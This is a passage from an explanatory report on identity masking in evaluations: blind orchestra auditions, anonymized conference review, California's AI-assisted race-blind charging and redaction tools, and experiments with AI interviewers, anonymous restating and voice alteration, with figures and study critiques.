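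The orchestras chose which rounds to screen, so the study was not a randomized trial. But each orchestra's policy applied to all instruments. A difference between orchestras could explain the result only if it helped women on some instruments and men on others, which seems unlikely.

Studies of French teacher recruitment have found the opposite pattern, with women in male-dominated subjects such as physics moving up the rankings between an anonymous written test and an oral one. Parodi and colleagues respond that the two tests may measure different skills. Auditions avoid this problem because candidates perform the same kind of task with and without the screen. The team's French journal article, *À l'aveugle ?* (Ravet, Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues, 2025), covers the screen's effects.

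### Who reaches the audition

Selection before the audition also limits what a screen can do about race. Goldin and Rouse could identify sex from most first names but had no data on other characteristics. Fang and O'Flaherty used lists of Asian surnames to extend the roster analysis to eight orchestras between 1931 and 1995. They found, after adjusting for year and orchestra, that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with screens as without them.

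Part of the increase may have come from more Asian musicians auditioning, but Fang and O'Flaherty had no records of who auditioned. They argue that such a rise in auditions would still count as a benefit. Auditions are expensive to attend, so musicians who expect discrimination may stay away until a screen makes them expect to be judged fairly.

The numbers were small, since orchestras rarely had more than five or six Asian members. Training a professional player takes 25 to 30 years, so the supply of Asian musicians depended on how many Asian children had started lessons decades earlier. Adjusting for the year removes growth that affected every orchestra equally, but it would not remove faster growth in the cities whose orchestras adopted screens early.

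Black and Latino musicians remain rare in top US ensembles, making up 1.8% and 2.5% of players in a 2014 study. The *New York Times* critic Anthony Tommasini cited these figures in 2020 when he argued against blind auditions, according to Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (2020). The figures do not show that screened juries discriminate. A jury can choose only from the players who audition, and a screen cannot add players who never had lessons or could not afford to travel. Removing the screen would let a jury deliberately favor under-represented musicians, but also let it act on prejudice against them.

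### Masking the authors of conference papers

An author's reputation, as well as their sex or race, can bias research reviewers. The Japan Times reported that when the Hubble Space Telescope's reviewers stopped seeing who had written proposals, women won observing time at a higher rate than men for the first time in 18 years of records. More time also went to researchers at lesser-known institutions. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better proposals from women that year.

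*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Cosyne, a leading conference in computational neuroscience. The organizers received 657 submissions for the 2020 meeting, each with a short description and a two-page summary. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to either see or not see the authors' names, and randomly assigned each submission to two reviewers from each group. Both groups scored the same submissions, so differences between submissions cannot explain a difference between the groups. The reviewers knew that the conference was using both blind and non-blind review but did not know about the experiment. The conference accepted submissions based on their scores.

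The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The applicant is the author who would present the work.

| Applicants compared | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers / students | 6.26 / 5.73 | 5.92 / 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution / lower-ranked | 6.41 / 5.62 | 6.12 / 5.59 |
| Men / women | 6.04 / 5.82 | 5.85 / 5.76 |

Masking reduced the gap between senior researchers and students by about two-thirds. It also reduced the gap between institutions by about a third, though this result is less certain. The gap between male and female applicants shrank too, but the change could be due to chance. Papers whose senior author was a woman showed no sign of benefiting.

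Students' scores hardly changed, and the gap closed because senior researchers' scores fell. In the Canadian government's pilot, masking also narrowed a gap mainly by reducing the majority's success. At the conference, though, the drop in senior researchers' scores helped students directly, because the organizers gave a limited number of places to the highest-scoring papers. Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than comparable senior researchers to get in if the organizers had used only scores from reviewers who saw names, compared with a difference of one point if they had used only masked scores.

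Masking's effect on the acceptance gap between institutions depended on how selective the conference was. The organizers accepted 61% of submissions that year, and at that rate masking would have barely changed the gap. At a 30% rate, it would have cut a 17-point gap by 10 points, because reviewers' preference for top institutions mostly affected papers with high scores.

This trial is better evidence about status bias than about illegal discrimination, because career stage and a university's prestige are not protected characteristics. Its estimate for sex, which is protected, is imprecise. Masking might have raised women's chances of acceptance relative to men's by as much as 16 points or lowered them by about four.

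The economist Rebecca Blank found smaller effects in an older trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991. The trial randomly assigned papers to referees who knew the authors' names or to referees who did not. Uchida calculates from Blank's results that the acceptance rate for papers from top-20 institutions was 13.5 percentage points higher than for other papers when referees saw names, and 11.5 points higher when they did not.

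Much of that narrowing came from masked referees being stricter with everyone. Acceptance fell from about 23% to 19% for top-20 institutions and from 10% to 8% for the rest. With or without masking, authors at top-20 institutions were about two and a half times as likely as others to get a paper accepted. Acceptance fell most for authors at institutions just below the very top, from 21% to 13%. Uchida found a similar pattern among the conference's applicants, though it could have been due to chance.

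### Whether masking lowers the quality of selection

Masking could make selection worse if it hides useful information, such as an author's career stage in a field where senior researchers write better papers on average. The orchestra studies cannot test this because they do not measure how well musicians played after being hired.

Uchida tested this by following the submissions for five years. By then 71% had at least one citation and 55% had appeared in print. Masked and unmasked scores predicted citations equally well. With either kind of score, a paper ranked ten places higher out of 100 was, on average, 2.6 places higher in the ranking by citations. Masked scores were slightly better at predicting publication in influential journals, but the difference could be due to chance.

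The papers that masked reviewers would have chosen were about as successful as the other reviewers' choices. Uchida can generally rule out a loss of more than five citations per paper, or a tenth of a standard deviation. But the average submission had only about 26 citations, so a loss of up to a fifth of that average remains possible.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Researchers may cite famous authors more readily, which would make unmasked reviewers look better at spotting good work than they are. Acceptance itself could also have attracted citations, but papers just above the cut-off were not clearly cited more than those just below it.

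If the conference had switched from unmasked to masked scores, 30% of the accepted papers would have been rejected. Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to disagreement between individual reviewers rather than to names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes another conference experiment in which every submission received both kinds of review, and the two agreed on only 40% of the top submissions. An author who loses a place under masking may simply have had different reviewers.

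Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in 2024 to find out why masking did not reduce quality, asking reviewers to predict how each submission would fare. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (VoxEU, 2025) explains that reviewers were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks. This was statistical discrimination based partly on a mistake. Hiding the names removed both the mistake and any useful information the names contained.

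Neither belief explained the preference for top-20 institutions. Uchida considers this consistent with a preference for prestige itself, which would be closer to taste-based discrimination. But this interpretation rests on ruling out only the beliefs Uchida measured, so another motive could also explain the preference.

Orchestras may have made a similar mistake about women, since one argument for preferring men was that women would take more leave or quit sooner. Goldin and Rouse found that women stayed about as long as men. In their data, women took 0.067 leaves a year and men 0.061, a difference that could be due to chance, so knowing a candidate's sex would not have helped a jury predict absence.

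### How often reviewers can identify authors

It is harder to hide who wrote a paper than who is playing an excerpt at an audition. Authors choose the topic, methods, references and wording, which can reveal their identity, and they may already have posted a version online. At the Cosyne conference, 17% of the submissions were available online during the review. Uchida found similar effects after excluding those submissions.

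Masked reviewers could also guess who had written a submission, and most guesses were wrong. Guessing was optional, so the error rate among all reviewers might have been higher or lower. The effects of masking remained after Uchida dropped the reviews with correct guesses. This suggests that leaked identities did not distort the result much, at least at a conference where reviewers see two pages of early work rather than a full paper.

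Those guesses date from 2019. A reviewer could now use an AI system to search for earlier versions of the work and compare its references and phrasing with what each likely author has published. Each clue may be weak, but the clues add up, as they do on a job application. The human error rate in 2019 is therefore a poor guide to how well masking would work against a reviewer who used AI to look for the author.

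Wording can also produce a gap even if nobody identifies the author. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* found that women's research proposals received lower scores than men's even when reviewers scored them without names. It attributes much of this gap to differences in how often men and women used broad and narrow words. The gap was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the text of titles and descriptions. Yet the wording that earned higher scores did not predict better research afterwards.

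Hiding names cannot fix a score that is biased in this way, and can prevent others from correcting it. Suppose interviewers give men five points too many, and a man scores 82 and a woman 80. A manager who knows about the bias and the candidates' sex can correct the man's score to 77 and choose the woman, but a manager who sees only the scores will choose the man. The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes three experiments, with 3,621 participants, in which hiring managers chose whether to see such information. They often avoided using it because they feared appearing biased, even when the researchers had told them the scores were unfair. In the US, an employer that adjusted scores by sex would also risk a claim of disparate treatment.

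## AI redaction of race in prosecutors' case files

In race-blind charging, software redacts signs of race from a police report before a prosecutor first reads it. Names, physical descriptions and addresses appear throughout the report, and the prosecutor needs the rest of the text to decide whether to charge the suspect. The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the redacted report, then reads the full file and makes a final one. California has required this procedure since January 2025. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) counted at least 119,030 cases that went through bc2, the AI redaction tool they had built, in 2025.

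### The San Francisco pilot

The procedure began with a pilot in San Francisco in 2019 and 2020, which Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, describe. Their software redacted five kinds of information:

- explicit mentions of race
- some physical descriptions, including hair and eye color
- names and nicknames
- locations, such as streets and neighborhoods
- police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer is stationed

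The software found much of this by matching patterns. For example, it had a list of every street in the area, but treated a match as a street only if it followed a number or came before a word such as "road". Otherwise it would have deleted every ordinary use of the word "main". It also had to remove "Black" from "Black male" but keep "black" in "black car".

The software replaced each name with a label such as "Victim 1" and used the same label throughout the case, because black bars could have left prosecutors unable to tell who had hit whom. It left people's sex visible, since this can affect whether a fight looks mutual or one-sided.

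Each case then went through two reviews.

1. On the first working morning after the suspect entered jail, a prosecutor read the redacted narrative. The prosecutor also saw the proposed charges, the sex, age, height and weight of the people involved, and flags for features such as gang involvement.
2. The prosecutor chose "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge", and added a short comment.
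3. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full report, looked at any photographs or video, and made the final decision.
4. If the final decision differed from the first, the prosecutor had to explain why in writing.

The prosecutor can see the suspect's race by the time of the final decision, so redaction can affect that decision only if the first decision influences it. The written explanation is meant to give the first decision that influence.

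### What the redacted reports gave away

To measure leakage, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested how well a person and several statistical models could tell which cases involved a Black suspect. The person, a member of the research team who had read reports from the same area, first estimated the probability that each report involved a Black suspect, then picked the report with a Black suspect from pairs of reports.

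| Information available | Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged charge only | Model | 0.63 |
| Redacted report, read singly | Person | 0.65 |
| Redacted reports, read in pairs | Person | 0.70 |
| Redacted report | Model | 0.75 |
| Full file, without the suspect's recorded race | Model | 0.92 |

The right baseline for judging the redaction is an AUC of 0.63, rather than the 0.5 of pure guessing. Prosecutors need to know the alleged crime to decide whether to charge someone, and some charges are more common among Black suspects than among other suspects, so race would remain this predictable even if the mask hid everything else. But police propose the charges, and if they accuse Black suspects of more serious crimes for the same conduct, using this baseline wrongly treats the resulting signal as unavoidable.

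Harvard Kennedy School describes the redaction as close to the theoretical limit. That fits the human reader's results, which were not clearly better than the baseline. The model's results were clearly better than the baseline, and by that measure redaction removed about 60% of the signal that perfect redaction could have removed. Some of what remained may have come from the suspect's age, sex or gang flag, which the prosecutor also saw. A prosecutor who has read reports from the same streets for years might also notice more than the researcher did.

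The same researcher redacted 30 narratives by hand for comparison with the software's versions. The software caught 97% of what it should have removed (recall), and 93% of its redactions were correct (precision). Each narrative needed about 100 redactions, so if every item had an independent 3% chance of being missed, about 95% of narratives would still contain at least one missed item. Real errors probably cluster in the harder reports, which would make the true share lower, but a single missed name can reveal someone's race.

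### Charging decisions in the pilot

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had hoped to run a randomized trial. Their system randomly selected up to 20 felony cases a day for masked review, but the supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. The table shows the share of cases in which they ultimately brought charges, before adjustment for differences between the cases.

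| Suspect | With a masked review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| All cases | 57% | 52% |

After adjusting for the type of crime, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other factors, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that masked review multiplied the odds of being charged by 0.9 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4). For a group with a 52% charging rate, that interval covers rates from 39% to 60% under masked review.

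The 0.9 applies only to white suspects, because the model allows the effect of masking to vary by race and uses white suspects as its reference group. The estimate relevant to discrimination is how masking changed the gap between Black and white suspects. Without masking, Black suspects had 1.2 times the odds of being charged compared with similar white suspects. Masking multiplied this ratio by 0.7, which would more than remove the gap, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.3 and so includes no change. The 17-point rise for Hispanic suspects in the table also shrank after adjustment and could be due to chance.

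In their first decisions, made from the redacted reports, prosecutors favored charges in 68% of cases. After reading the full files, they charged 57%. They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases, or about a third. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest three explanations for the drop:

- Prosecutors may be harsher toward people whom the redacted report makes anonymous.
- They may expect the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it does.
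- They may choose "charge" when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later switch from dismissal to charging.

The third explanation works only if that switch is harder to justify than the reverse, because prosecutors had to explain switches in both directions. The drop also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing race, because prosecutors saw the new evidence at the same time.

### Why the pilot cannot settle whether masking works

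The pilot found no clear effect in an office where there may have been little bias to remove. In the office's decisions over the previous six years, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in charging rates between white suspects and comparable Black or Hispanic suspects. Prosecutors' decisions may be more biased elsewhere. A study of 36,659 people in the federal system, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite, traced much of the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants to prosecutors' initial choice of charges.

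The pilot would also have missed a moderate effect. The charging rate for Black suspects whose cases had a masked review has a margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points. The same few prosecutors handled both masked and unmasked cases, so if the redacted reports made them more careful with unredacted ones, the comparison would understate the benefit of masking.

Other evidence on bias at this stage is mixed. In *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?*, Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong (2025) studied grand juries, groups of citizens who decide whether felony cases should go ahead. The jurors see defendants' names but not their race, and did not treat people with distinctively Black names worse. Hoekstra and colleagues estimate that racial bias among jurors explains at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions between Black and white people. But a prosecutor who decides dozens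 of cases a week may have different habits from grand jurors.

### California's law

California's legislators passed the race-blind charging law unanimously in 2022, before anyone had shown that the procedure changed decisions. By then Yolo County had built the software into its case management system for misdemeanors and felonies, according to *Race Blind Charging* (Yolo County District Attorney's Office, 2022).

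The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) requires every prosecuting agency to use redacted police reports and criminal histories when first deciding whether to charge a suspect. The prosecutor then reviews the full file and chooses the specific charges. If the decision changes after the second review, the prosecutor must record the reason, which people can request after sentencing or dismissal. Agencies must make their data available to researchers.

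California's guidelines require the same prosecutor to do both reviews, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024). They also require agencies to validate an AI redaction tool before using it.

Agencies may exclude many kinds of case:

- homicides, hate crimes, gang crimes, domestic violence and sex crimes
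- physical confrontations captured on video
- abuse cases that depend on certain interviews
- financial cases with too many documents to redact
- public corruption
- cases that the agency helped investigate or that went through a grand jury

The law gives reasons for these exclusions, such as the importance of a witness's credibility or, in hate crimes, of racial hostility. Agencies can add exclusions, and the San Bernardino County District Attorney also excludes identity theft and computer fraud. The exclusions cover many of the crimes with the longest sentences. Chohlas-Wood told Law360 that masking matters less in serious cases such as murder, which prosecutors review more thoroughly, and more where they decide "casually and subconsciously" (Poggio, 2025, *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*). This is plausible but does not fit gang cases well, since a prosecutor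 could easily draw on racial assumptions in judging who belongs to a gang.

New York may also require masked reviews. A bill introduced in January 2026 would require state guidelines by January 2027 and the reviews a year later, with similar exclusions, according to BillTrack50's *NY A10072* (2026). The last action listed is the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

### Redaction with language models

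The pilot's pattern-matching software needed tuning to local street names and report formats, which was impractical for a state with about 600 law enforcement agencies. Walia and colleagues therefore built bc2 around a large language model. The new tool extracts the text from a report, including scanned pages, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find the narrative sections and then, in a second request, to redact them. If the model changes too much text outside the redactions, bc2 rejects the result and tries again.

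Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from 88 US jurisdictions. They used a stronger language model to search for anything bc2 had missed, then corrected the results using a sample that a person had checked. The table shows the share of narratives with at least one mention of each kind of information.

| | Original | 2019 software, not tuned locally | bc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
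| Race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 85.1% | 3.8% |

Only a quarter of the original narratives stated anyone's race or ethnicity, while nearly all contained names and places. Deleting only racial terms would therefore leave most narratives unchanged.

An early version of bc2 left something unredacted in 30% of narratives, compared with 6.7% for the current version. The early version sometimes missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and it left foreign-language quotations in place. The current version replaces these quotations with marked English translations. Walia and colleagues found the errors in the same reports they used for the final test, so they warn that the tool may do somewhat worse on new reports.

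### The law leaves out location

The binding section of California's law covers only "direct means" of identifying race, although the summary printed with the law refers to removing "all means". The state's rules require agencies to redact race or ethnicity, names, and skin color, but not locations, which bc2 also removes.

Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that recorded the arrested person's race to estimate how much difference this makes. A language model rated what the names, places, clothing, speech and other details in each narrative suggested about race. Statistical models then used these ratings to predict whether the person was white. The AUC compares people only within the same county, because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from.

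| Information left in the narrative | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.70 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.63 |
| Only the alleged offense, county population and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

If 0.53 is the lowest achievable figure, the state's rules remove about 41% of the avoidable signal and bc2 removes about 66%. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its redaction list. These figures assume that each redaction succeeds, because the researchers deleted whole channels from the model instead of testing the redacted text. They also depend on how well a language model detects racial cues. They aren't directly comparable with the pilot's figures, which concerned Black suspects in one city.

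Redaction should probably leave some racial cues in place. A victim's exact words may suggest the speaker's race through dialect, but a prosecutor may need them to judge what happened. Walia and colleagues also raise the possibility that in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that every masked suspect does and treat them all more harshly.

### How offices have complied

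When Walia and colleagues requested records in early 2025, 29 of California's 58 county prosecutors' offices used bc2 and 17 used commercial or in-house software. Five were not complying and seven did not reply. That July, Poggio put the number of counties using bc2 at 34.

San Francisco, where the pilot took place, was one of the five. Poggio reported that its district attorney said the office needed about $1.4 million for software and some seven new staff. The lab provides bc2 free, but prosecutors must still read each case twice. Offices using it said informally that this added about 20% to the time they spent on a case. Other offices started gradually. San Bernardino, which built its own system because it doubted that sharing files with a university was lawful, began with cases from one police agency.

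A memo from a Los Angeles prosecutors' office, *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* (Katz, 2025), announced a system that also redacts the language a person speaks and the names of gangs. The office referred 93,091 cases for masked review in 2025 and completed 58,625 of the reviews, or 63%. It did not explain why the rest were not completed. The 16 other offices that reported figures for bc2 completed about 85%.

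Those offices recorded 7,972 cases in which a prosecutor could not carry out the masked review. The table shows the total for each of the main reasons they gave, and some cases had more than one reason.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor knew about the case or had seen identifying information | 3,680 |
| The narrative was missing or incomplete | 1,678 |
| Redaction had missed signs of race | 1,138 |
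| The prosecutor needed more evidence | 770 |
| The redacted text was hard to read | 751 |

The most common problem is that a prosecutor already knows about the case, from speaking to the police or recognizing the incident. This is especially likely in a small county. In Inyo County, it ruled out a masked review in about one case in seven.

Walia and colleagues report that offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of processed reports. That rate appears to count Los Angeles cases in the total, although that office did not report its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%, and individual offices range from almost zero in San Luis Obispo to nearly 4% in Contra Costa. These figures include only failures that prosecutors noticed and recorded.

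### The randomized trial

Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a larger trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, that should give a better answer than the pilot. They planned to randomize about 49,000 cases in five prosecutors' offices, enough to detect the effect if masking eliminated a charging gap of less than three percentage points. Some cases would follow the usual procedure and the rest would go through both reviews. The trial is mainly meant to test whether masking narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure whether masking changes the overall charging rate, since prosecutors might lose empathy for people they know only by a label.

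The team sought partner offices in California, Missouri and Washington, according to *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial. In it, Chohlas-Wood said his "nightmare scenario" was a well-intentioned policy that made things worse. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* says the team will also survey people on whether they see the process as fair.

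The registration, last updated in December 2024, lists the trial as in development. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently concluded it but gave no results, and none appear to be public.

The trial will not isolate the effect of masking, because prosecutors in the masked group also make an early decision and have to justify changing it. Either step could make them more careful. To separate these effects, the trial would need a third group of cases in which prosecutors reviewed the full report twice.

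### Bias before and after the masked decision

Public defenders object that masking comes too late. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Law360 that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced, mostly Black and brown neighborhoods. San Francisco's public defenders made a similar point about who gets stopped and arrested. Chohlas-Wood agrees that masking will not fix disparities in policing, and Jeff Reisig, Yolo County's district attorney, called it "a start". Reisig's reply is reasonable if prosecutors add their own bias, which masking could remove, but otherwise masking leaves the disparity unchanged.

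The police report may also be biased. Redaction removes a suspect's name and race but keeps the officer's account of whether the suspect was aggressive or resisted arrest. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) warn that police reports can misrepresent events and reflect racial bias. Their paper, *Learning About Police Bias*, found that introducing police body cameras in North Carolina reduced incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5%. In race-blind charging, prosecutors usually see video only at the second review, after committing to a view based on the officer's account. Having to explain a change might make them slower to abandon that view.

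Some prosecutors may already be correcting for biased policing. *Justice without Sight?*, Tambornino's critique of California's law, cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 North Carolina cases. Prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on racial bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar white defendants. Masking race could prevent this correction, much as anonymous résumés seem to have done in France. A California prosecutor could still make the correction at the second review, but would have to put the reason in writing, and state law forbids seeking a conviction based on race.

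Bias can also enter through the choice of charges, which California leaves to the second review. Clark (2026), in *Stacking the Charges*, found that prosecutors in Cook County, Illinois, add more secondary charges to cases with Black defendants. Masking race only for the decision whether to charge someone would not prevent this, because prosecutors could still add charges after learning the suspect's race.

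## Experiments with AI that speaks, rewrites or interviews for people

Redaction only removes parts of a text, but AI can also reword a person's view, interview an applicant in place of a recruiter, or change how a speaker sounds. These forms of mediation can change how the judge decides, which is the purpose of masking, but they can also change what the person being judged says, how that person feels about the process, and whether they stay in it. Most experiments have measured either the effects on the judge or the effects on the person being judged much better than the other.

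### Restating a junior's view anonymously

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Soohwan Lee and four colleagues tested whether an AI could protect people who disagree with those above them. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 online groups of four, each with three randomly assigned "seniors" and one "junior". The "minority" in the title means someone outranked and outnumbered, not a member of an ethnic group.

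1. Each group had 20 minutes to choose a team leader or a contractor. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one.
2. The seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior took a risk by disagreeing.
3. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a counterargument of its own after every eight messages.
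4. In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the AI a private message. The AI rephrased it and posted it as its own opinion, mixed in with its other counterarguments. The seniors did not know that this channel existed.

The table shows how much the juniors typed and their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety means feeling free to disagree without fear of the consequences.

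| | No AI | AI argues on its own | AI also restates the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors who could have the AI restate their views felt less safe and less satisfied than juniors in discussions without it. They typed 23% more text but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the AI raised participation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made juniors feel worse. Only 12 juniors tried it, so all these differences are rough estimates.

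The AI hid who had spoken, but the chat labeled its messages as coming from an AI, and some seniors ignored them for that reason. One said the AI's words carried less weight because "it wasn't a person". Only the junior knew whose argument the group had just ignored. When the AI posted only its own arguments, the seniors could ignore them without rejecting anyone, and the junior was no longer the only one disagreeing.

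Having the AI restate their points also made the juniors' task harder. They had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait for its next turn, and the group might have moved on by then. One junior complained that the AI had expressed an idea "too formally". A junior whose argument persuaded the seniors would have received no credit for it.

Neither version of the AI changed the seniors' decisions much. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that the groups chose what the seniors preferred in 80% of cases across all conditions.

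The harm could have come from the AI label or from hiding the author, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Attributing the message to "a member of the group" would keep a human label on it, but would also identify the junior member, who was the only likely dissenter.

### Who decides when an AI does the interview

Jabarian and Henkel tested AI interviewers in a much larger trial, involving real jobs, with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Some applicants were assigned to a human interviewer, some to an AI interviewer, and a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardized test.

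*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that the main estimates compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI. Recruiters made offers to 8.7% of applicants in the human group and 9.7% in the AI group. The share who took a job and were still in it a month later was 4.6% in the human group and 5.4% in the AI group. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker workers.

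Recruiters could hear the recordings, so the AI did not hide applicants' identities from them. It did change the interviews, though. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. A more uniform interview gives a recruiter less room to ask some applicants easier questions or allow them more chances to explain themselves.

In the trial, recruiters evaluated the interviews they conducted, while a recruiter who had not taken part evaluated the AI's interviews. Some of the increase in offers could therefore come from separating interviewing from evaluation, which an employer could do without AI by having one recruiter ask the questions and another score the answers.

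### Whether AI interviews reduced discrimination

In a survey after the interview, 5.98% of applicants in the human group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30% in the AI group. Jabarian has since cited this result as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other systems, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

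The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion. Only 14% of the people invited completed it, and the percentages correspond to about 22 of 368 people in the human group and 62 of 1,880 in the AI group. At the AI group's rate, the human group would have produced about 12 reports instead of 22.

The survey also measured how applicants felt. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that many applicants, especially women, felt less judged by the AI, even though there was no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated. Feeling less judged is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of fairer offers, because applicants' feelings can change while recruiters' decisions stay the same.

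The headline results do not compare women's and men's offer rates under each kind of interviewer, so they do not show which group benefited from the overall increase of one percentage point. Women made up 60% of applicants, so the same increase would result if only women's offer rate rose, by 1.7 points, or if only men's rose, by 2.6 points.

Recruiters gave about equal weight to the interview and the language test when they had interviewed the applicant themselves, but relied less on the interview and more on the test when the AI had done the interview. This could move a disparity from the interview to the test if one group does worse on the test for reasons unrelated to the job.

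### When applicants can choose the mediator

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. They had slightly lower test scores on average than those who picked a human, so an employer who knows an applicant's choice learns something about that applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this problem that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with the trial's data. In the model, if employers take the choice into account, weaker applicants do worse than they would if employers assigned interviewers at random.

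The same problem could affect any optional mask. If applicants who expect discrimination are the ones who ask to hide their names, a hidden name becomes a clue to the applicant's group. An employer can avoid this by masking every application or by not telling the recruiter which applicants asked for masking.

### Recorded interviews and the people who leave

An interview's format can also affect a group by changing how many of its members complete the interview. In a US trial, Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews drove away more women than men. They also tested a live online interview with a person, which reduced the share of applicants who continued by 17 percentage points, compared with 45 for recorded interviews. The 17-point figure has a margin of error of about ten points because only 94 applicants were in the live group. In a separate experiment, people interested in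 the same jobs expected more competition and thought the process was less fair when the interview was recorded.

AI scoring of the recordings shortlisted more women than human scoring did, and it also raised the share of underrepresented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, by over seven percentage points. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the human scores at predicting who would be doing well in the labor market a year later. This makes it less likely that the AI favored these groups at the expense of accuracy. However, other employers helped determine who did well, and their decisions may have been biased too.

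*Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments in which recruiters received reports on interviews conducted by AI. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. This result is compatible with a gender gap like the one Avery and colleagues found. If about 40% of applicants finish and the completion rate is five percentage points lower for women than for men, gender explains about 0.3% of the variation, yet women are about one-eighth less likely than men to finish. Employers can therefore detect such gaps better by comparing each group's completion rate than by measuring how well group membership predicts dropping out.

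### Altered voices in technical interviews

*We built voice modulation to mask gender in technical interviews* is interviewing.io's own account of a 2016 test on its platform, where programmers practice job interviews anonymously. Software made men sound like women and women sound like men during live conversation. Before the test, men had advanced to the next round 1.4 times as often as women and averaged 3 out of 4 for technical skill, compared with 2.5 for women, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

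According to D'haeseleer's (2016) summary, the test covered 234 interviews, and the apparent gender of the voice had no effect on the results. This is some evidence against a large bias triggered by voice, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. If half of the interviews used altered voices and about half of the candidates passed, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Jezebel noted that the design assumed only the sound of a voice reveals gender. Word choice or manner could also reveal it, so it would be useful to ask interviewers whether they thought they had spoken to a man or a woman.

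Aline Lerner, who ran the test, offered another explanation for the original gap. More women than men left the platform after one or two bad interviews, and the gap disappeared when she excluded everyone who had left this way. But this exclusion removes more low scores from the women's average than from the men's, so it would narrow the gap whatever had caused those scores, including biased interviewers. The finding that more women left still matters, because changing how they sounded would not by itself persuade them to try again.

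### Accent conversion in call centers

In a call center, the customer decides whether to stay on the line, be polite and leave a good rating. Quamer and colleagues tested how their accent conversion system changed the sound of speech, but they did not test how customers treat the speaker.

To test for discrimination, researchers would turn on accent conversion for randomly chosen calls and compare ratings, abuse and completed requests for workers with different accents. They would also have to measure clarity, because customers may give a bad rating when they can't understand the worker, and conversion reduced clarity in Quamer and colleagues' tests. If conversion reduced both hostility and clarity, the two effects could cancel out in the average rating.

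Customers' ratings would also not show how the change affects workers. Some workers may welcome calls with less abuse, while others may resent having to sound like someone else. Studies would need to measure, separately from the ratings, workers' views and how long they stay in the job.

### An interviewer with a face

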